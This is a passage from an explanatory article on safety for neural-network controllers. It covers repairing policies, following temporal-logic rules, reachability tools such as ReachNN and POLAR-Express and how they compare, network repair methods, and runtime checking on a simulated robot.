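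Zhou and colleagues tried both repairs on a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Under the original policy, the car reached the top in 83.8 steps on average but exceeded a newly imposed speed limit. Naive repair raised the average to 89.3 steps, while minimally deviating repair raised it to only 84.9.

The driving test used a policy trained on recordings of a human driving at 8 metres per second. It handled a roundabout well until Zhou and colleagues added a patch of road with no friction, where the car skidded out of its lane. The car had to return to the lane within five seconds. The original policy failed, but the other three controllers in the table succeeded. The backup had only an approximate model of how the car moves.

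| Controller on the slippery road | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original policy with backup | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimally deviating repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

Zhou and colleagues then removed the slippery patch. The naively repaired policy still steered inwards, as if the patch were there, and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane. The other repaired policy stayed in the middle. This is the best evidence for keeping the deviation small, since a repair for one rare event should not worsen ordinary driving.

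Neither repair comes with a proof that the new policy is safe. Zhou and colleagues judged safety by whether the backup intervened in sampled runs, with 20 per round for the valley and 10 for the roundabout. So few runs can easily miss a rare failure. An engineer could run many more, or keep the backup attached to the repaired policy and accept the computation it requires. Li's group later developed repairs that change a network's weights and come with proofs.

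### New rules without new training

All three methods train or repair a policy for one task. In *One Subgoal at a Time* (NeurIPS 2025), Guo and colleagues train a single policy that can follow temporal-logic formulas it was not trained on. DBLP lists other safe-learning papers from the group in 2025, including one on learning from a fixed set of recordings and several on groups of vehicles or robots.

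The method, GenZ-LTL, first translates a formula into a Büchi automaton, which is like the automata in Li's CAREER proposal but can also represent tasks that never end. A run satisfies the formula if it passes through certain "accepting" stages infinitely often. At each stage, some events lead towards an accepting stage and others make success impossible. The agent therefore always has the same kind of problem, reaching one thing while avoiding others. For "(not yellow) U blue", it must reach a blue region and avoid yellow ones on the way.

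During training, the agent practises on random reach-and-avoid problems and never sees a whole formula. Guo and colleagues measure safety by the worst moment of a run instead of a total. They set h to 1 in a forbidden region and −1 elsewhere, and define

V_h(s) = the maximum of h over the rest of the run

A single violation makes V_h equal to 1. The aim is to maximise reward while keeping V_h at or below zero wherever that is possible. The training algorithm does this with a penalty whose weight it learns for each state, so the trained network only approximately satisfies the strict constraint in the problem statement.

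The number of possible subgoals grows exponentially with the number of basic statements. Guo and colleagues avoid much of this growth by using the fact that colours no longer matter once the subgoal is fixed. The robot then needs to sense only how far it is from its target and from the nearest thing it must avoid. This requires a separate sensor reading for every relevant combination of labels, and all the sensors must work the same way. Simulated distance sensors meet these requirements, but a single camera would not without further processing.

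In tests, a simulated robot drove among coloured regions whose positions changed from run to run. On the four hardest finite tasks, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of runs and broke a rule in 1%. The best competing method, DeepLTL, succeeded in 87% and broke a rule in 3%. A third method, RAD-embeddings, almost never broke a rule but succeeded in only 70% of runs.

The gap was larger on tasks that never end. One formula required the robot to keep visiting blue and green regions forever and never touch yellow or magenta ones. GenZ-LTL broke this rule in 7% of runs and DeepLTL in 39%. These runs were ten times as long as the training episodes but still finite, and longer runs would give the robot more chances to fail.

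GenZ-LTL can also abandon a subgoal that turns out to be impossible. In one test, the robot could finish either by reaching a place that was both blue and green or by reaching a magenta region, but no blue region overlapped a green one. The competing methods tended to get stuck. GenZ-LTL abandoned the blue-and-green subgoal after a time limit based on how long subgoals had taken in training, then headed for the magenta region.

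The agent chooses one subgoal at a time without checking whether its choice will make a later step impossible. A delivery robot might take the nearer of two parcels and then get stuck behind a one-way door. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can report failure on a task that has a solution. If the robot can return to the start, it can try other sequences of subgoals, but a car that has taken the wrong exit at speed may not be able to go back.

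## What can be proved about a neural controller after training?

Model checking suited Zhou and Li's small grid, but a car's position and speed vary continuously, so reachability analysis works with sets of states. It starts from a set such as "any speed between 10 and 15 metres per second" and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach from there. If that set contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe under the conditions of the proof.

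For nonlinear systems in general, no algorithm can compute the reachable set exactly. Tools therefore compute an overapproximation, which contains all the reachable states and perhaps some unreachable ones. If the overapproximation contains an unsafe state, that state may be unreachable, so the tool has to return "unknown".

### A three-step example

Suppose a state x starts between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. A program that tracks only the ranges of x and u, [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5], has to allow for x = 1 and u = 0.5 at the same time, so it gets [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. But u is −0.5 when x is 1. A program that keeps the formula for u gets x − 0.5x = 0.5x, and therefore [−0.5, 0.5].

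| Step | Treating x and u as independent | Tracking their dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| 2 | [−2.25, 2.25] | [−0.25, 0.25] |
| 3 | [−3.375, 3.375] | [−0.125, 0.125] |

After three steps, the first interval is 27 times as wide as the second. If states beyond 2 were unsafe, the first program would raise a false alarm at step 2.

The second program can also prove safety for all time. After one step, every state is back inside the starting interval, so the same argument applies to every later step. Researchers call a set with this property an invariant. Without one, a proof covers only the steps the program has computed.

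Either way, the proof assumes that x starts between −1 and 1 and that the equation is right. If the real motor is five times as strong as in the model, the next state is x + 5u = −1.5x, and the system moves farther from zero at each step, even though the proof about the model is correct. Every tool in this section depends on the same kinds of assumption.

### One polynomial for the whole network

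A neural controller has no formula as simple as −0.5x. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019), a joint paper from Li's and Zhu's groups, replaces the network with a polynomial P and an error bound ε. The network's output must lie within ε of P(x) for every state x the system might be in at the current step. The polynomial preserves most of the dependence between state and action. An existing tool, Flow*, then computes how the physical system moves until the network computes its next action.

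ReachNN approximated the network with Bernstein polynomials, which are weighted averages of the network's outputs at evenly spaced points. Constructing them does not require derivatives, so they can approximate ReLU units, which output max(0, x) and have a kink at zero, as well as smooth units such as sigmoid and tanh. Of the two earlier tools compared with ReachNN, Sherlock handled only ReLU networks and Verisig only smooth ones. ReachNN could analyse both kinds, as well as networks that mix the two.

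The error bound relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how steep the network is. If the input changes by d, the output changes by at most L × d. The program divides the set of states into small cells and compares the network with the polynomial at the centre of each. Neither can change much within a cell, so a valid bound is

ε = L × (diagonal of a cell) + (largest difference at any centre)

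A steeper network needs smaller cells. With four inputs, doubling L requires 16 times as many samples to keep the first term the same.

ReachNN proved the required property for 16 of 24 controllers, but it was slow. On one problem with four state variables and sigmoid units, it ran for 32,499 seconds (about nine hours) without proving that the system reaches its target, while Verisig proved this in 34 seconds.

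One remedy is to train a smoother network, which Huang and colleagues tried on a pendulum balanced on a cart. The original controller had an L of 874.5, and the analysis became useless by the tenth of 25 steps. They trained a second network to copy the first, with a penalty λL in the loss, and the copy had an L of 14.7. With quadratic polynomials and the range of starting states in this test, their basic error formula gives a bound of about 31 for the original and about 0.5 for the copy. The copy controlled the pendulum about as well as the original, and the computed sets were much tighter.

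Later in 2019, Fan, Li and colleagues developed this idea into verification-aware knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" while staying easy to verify. The proof covers only the student, so an engineer has to install the student and check that it still drives well.

ReachNN* (2020) ran the sampling on a graphics processor (GPU) and offered distillation as an option. This made the analysis faster, but the number of samples still grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

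### Working through the layers

*POLAR* (2021), which the two groups presented at a conference in 2022, goes through the network one layer at a time using Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an error interval. In the three-step example, a network whose output is always within 0.01 of −0.5x has the Taylor model −0.5x + [−0.01, 0.01], and the next state has the Taylor model 0.5x + [−0.01, 0.01].

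At each layer, POLAR multiplies the incoming Taylor models by the weights, replaces every unit with a polynomial and an error interval, and passes the result on. Each unit has only one input, so POLAR can bound its error by sampling along a line, whereas ReachNN had to sample the whole state space.

The error intervals still grow from layer to layer, much like upright boxes drawn around a turning square. If a square is turned by 45°, the upright box around it is 41% wider than the square. If that box is turned by another 45°, the new upright box around it is twice as wide as the square, although the square itself would be back in its original outline. POLAR reduces this growth by first combining the matrices of successive layers, which correspond to the turns, and drawing a box only at the end.

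In *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) removed the sampling for ReLU units. The Bernstein polynomial of a ReLU unit never falls below the unit's true output, and the gap is largest at zero. For x between −1 and 1, the quadratic version is (x + 1)²/4, which equals 1/4 at zero. Lowering the polynomial by 1/8 therefore keeps it within 1/8 of the true output on that interval. On one problem, this cut the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds and gave tighter sets. POLAR-Express can also process many units of a layer in parallel, which helps with large problems but can slow down small ones.

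### How the tools compare

Wang and colleagues ran POLAR-Express and six rival tools on 30 problems. POLAR-Express was the only tool that proved or disproved the required property in all of them. The table gives times in seconds for five of the problems. "Unknown" means that the overapproximation was too large to prove or disprove the property.

| Tool | Four-variable problem (4 network inputs) | Cruise control (6 inputs) | Spacecraft docking (6 inputs) | Attitude control (6 inputs) | QUAD20 (12 inputs) |
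|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 0.52 | 2.75 | 45.5 | 8.6 | 529.3 |
| Verisig 2.0 | 24.3 | 1,980.2 | Unknown | Unknown | Failed in step 1 |
| α,β-CROWN + Flow* | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Failed after 3 steps |
| NNV | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Failed after 1 step |
| JuliaReach | 19.5 | Unknown | 37.3 | 19.9 | Failed after 25 steps |
| CORA | 2.7 | 3.7 | 33.5 | 1.9 | Failed after 20 steps |
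| RINO | 0.6 | 10.1 | Crashed | 121.3 | Crashed |

The first problem is the one on which ReachNN had spent nine hours, though on a different computer.

CORA was faster than POLAR-Express on docking and attitude control, so the claim in the paper's abstract that POLAR-Express has the best efficiency is too strong. The better argument for POLAR-Express is that it settled every problem, including QUAD20, on which all six other tools failed. But Wang and colleagues chose the settings for those tools, and the tools' developers might have got better results.

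The sets CORA first computed for QUAD20 did not contain the simulated paths, so they were not overapproximations. CORA's developers confirmed a bug, and the table gives the results after a fix. A proof from any of these tools depends on the tool's code being correct.

POLAR-Express took almost nine minutes on QUAD20, which has 12 state variables. Larger systems would be much harder, because a cubic polynomial has up to 35 terms in four variables and up to 455 in twelve. The controllers in these tests also receive only a short list of numbers, such as speeds and distances, whereas a camera supplies millions of pixels.

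POLAR took part in ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for such tools, in 2022. POLAR-Express is not among the five tools in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) or the four in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 entrants were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. These reports therefore do not show how POLAR-Express compares with the current versions of rival tools. The 2026 problems are still modest. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units must keep a car at a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes.

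The 2023 comparison is probably most out of date for α,β-CROWN, a network verifier that runs on GPUs. Wang and colleagues passed only its output ranges to Flow*, and this lost the dependence between state and action. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, instead keeps α,β-CROWN's bounds as functions of the state and combines them with Taylor models.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Haoyu Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from the same university, explains the method. It encloses each operation between two straight lines. For a ReLU unit with input x between −1 and 1, the upper line can be (x + 1)/2 and the lower line 0. If the final bounds are too loose, the program splits the set of states into pieces and tries again. In the ReLU example, splitting the range at zero removes the error, because the graph is a straight line on each side. A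 GPU can process tens of thousands of pieces at once, which helps to make up for the looseness of straight-line bounds.

The same program can check proofs that hold for all time, including those based on a Lyapunov function V. Here V must be zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must fall by at least a fixed fraction at every step, everywhere in a region the system cannot leave. In the three-step example, V = x² works because halving x reduces V by 75%. For a complicated system, someone has to find or train a suitable V before the verifier can check it.

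### Correcting a network's outputs

When verification fails, an engineer may want to repair the controller without training it again from scratch. Feisi Fu and Li's REASSURE (2022) does this for ReLU networks. Such a network divides its inputs into regions, and within each region its output follows a single linear formula. Suppose a network turns the steering wheel by up to 12° in a region where the limit is 10°. REASSURE leaves the existing weights alone and adds a small "patch" network that corrects the output there. It has four guarantees:

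- Sound: the patched network meets the requirement on the faulty input and throughout its region.
- Complete: the method finds a patch for any faulty input.
- Minimal: the patch changes the outputs as little as possible, so it would not lower 12° to 5° when 10° is enough.
- Local: outputs for inputs away from the region stay the same.

REGLO (2024), from Li's group and its partners, does change the weights, to repair failures of global robustness. Global robustness requires that a small change to any input in a whole region has only a small effect on the output, whereas each of AdvIBP's certificates covered a single image. If two inputs at most δ apart give outputs more than ε apart, the network's slope must exceed ε/δ somewhere between them. A ReLU network has a constant slope within each linear region, so REGLO can search for regions that are too steep. It then computes the smallest weight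 change that provably repairs them.

Neither guarantee shows that a car will be safe. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, five metres from a wall, will crash whatever its network does next. The network must brake earlier, and someone using REASSURE must specify where the network's outputs are wrong.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues tested REASSURE on a cruise controller. They already knew which states make a collision unavoidable, so a verifier could identify the faulty outputs. The patch changed 1.2% of the controller's actions, while retraining similar networks changed about 48% on average. But the verifier did not support the patched network's design, so the researchers could not prove that the repaired controller would avoid a crash.

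### Repairing the whole feedback loop

Kresse and colleagues also criticise repairs based on individual trajectories, including the runtime-safety-guided method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2020. These methods do not use the verifier's results during the repair, so any proof about all trajectories has to come afterwards. They also generally retrain the network, with no guarantee that it will pass verification. This criticism of the 2020 method seems fair, because it judged safety from sampled runs.

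Their alternative, ReachECO, requires a controller that divides the state space into a finite number of cells and takes one fixed action in each. It works as follows:

1. Compute the reachable sets step by step until one of them might lead to an unsafe state.
2. Search for other actions that would keep the system safe from there. If there are none, go back a step and search again.
3. Choose one action for each cell that satisfies all the requirements found so far, staying close to the original controller.
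4. Resume the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Any controller that ReachECO returns is safe for a chosen number of steps, or for all time if the analysis finds an invariant. The procedure always ends, but it may return "unknown". If it searches the actions exhaustively, it finds a repair whenever its overapproximation can verify one.

ReachECO repaired all five cruise controllers that Kresse and colleagues had trained, and proved each safe for all time. This took about 2 seconds when they supplied the states that make a crash unavoidable. When they specified only collisions as unsafe, it took about 19 seconds, and they had to limit the search to full braking because trying 11 actions would have taken too long.

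In another test, a simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells, some of which the sampled runs had almost never visited, and the new controller passed. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the 1,000 runs had missed a rare failure or the overapproximation had produced a false alarm. The repair was worthwhile in either case because a very small change made a proof possible.

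ReachECO cannot repair the ordinary networks that POLAR-Express analyses, because those networks' actions vary continuously with the state. Kresse and colleagues used controllers that are trained by gradient descent but run as digital circuits made of lookup tables. Their test systems also had few dimensions, and the search takes a lot of computation when the controller must act many steps before the danger.

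### Checking while the robot drives

A proof made in advance has to cover every starting state and obstacle the robot may meet. A robot that repeats the analysis as it drives can start from its current position and use the obstacles it has just detected. In *Case Study*, a paper from Zhu's group, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tried this with POLAR-Express on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. The neural controller had learned to turn left in an empty area, and they then added obstacles at random.

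Every 0.2 seconds, POLAR-Express computed the set of positions the robot could reach under the neural controller over the next ten steps. If this set overlapped an obstacle, a simple backup controller steered around it until the neural controller passed the check again. The robot avoided both single and multiple obstacles. Looking 30 steps ahead instead of ten took more computation and made the system more cautious, raising the backup's share of the driving time from 27% to 32%.

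With ten steps, the analysis took less than 0.2 seconds on average for polynomials up to degree three, but some checks could still finish too late. The robot's top speed is 0.22 metres per second, so it moves at most 4.4 centimetres between checks. A car travelling at 15 metres per second would move three metres in the same time. The check also relies on the robot's estimate of its own position.

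Yang and colleagues assume that the backup is safe without verifying it. They acknowledge that the backup could take the robot into a state from which the neural controller cannot recover.
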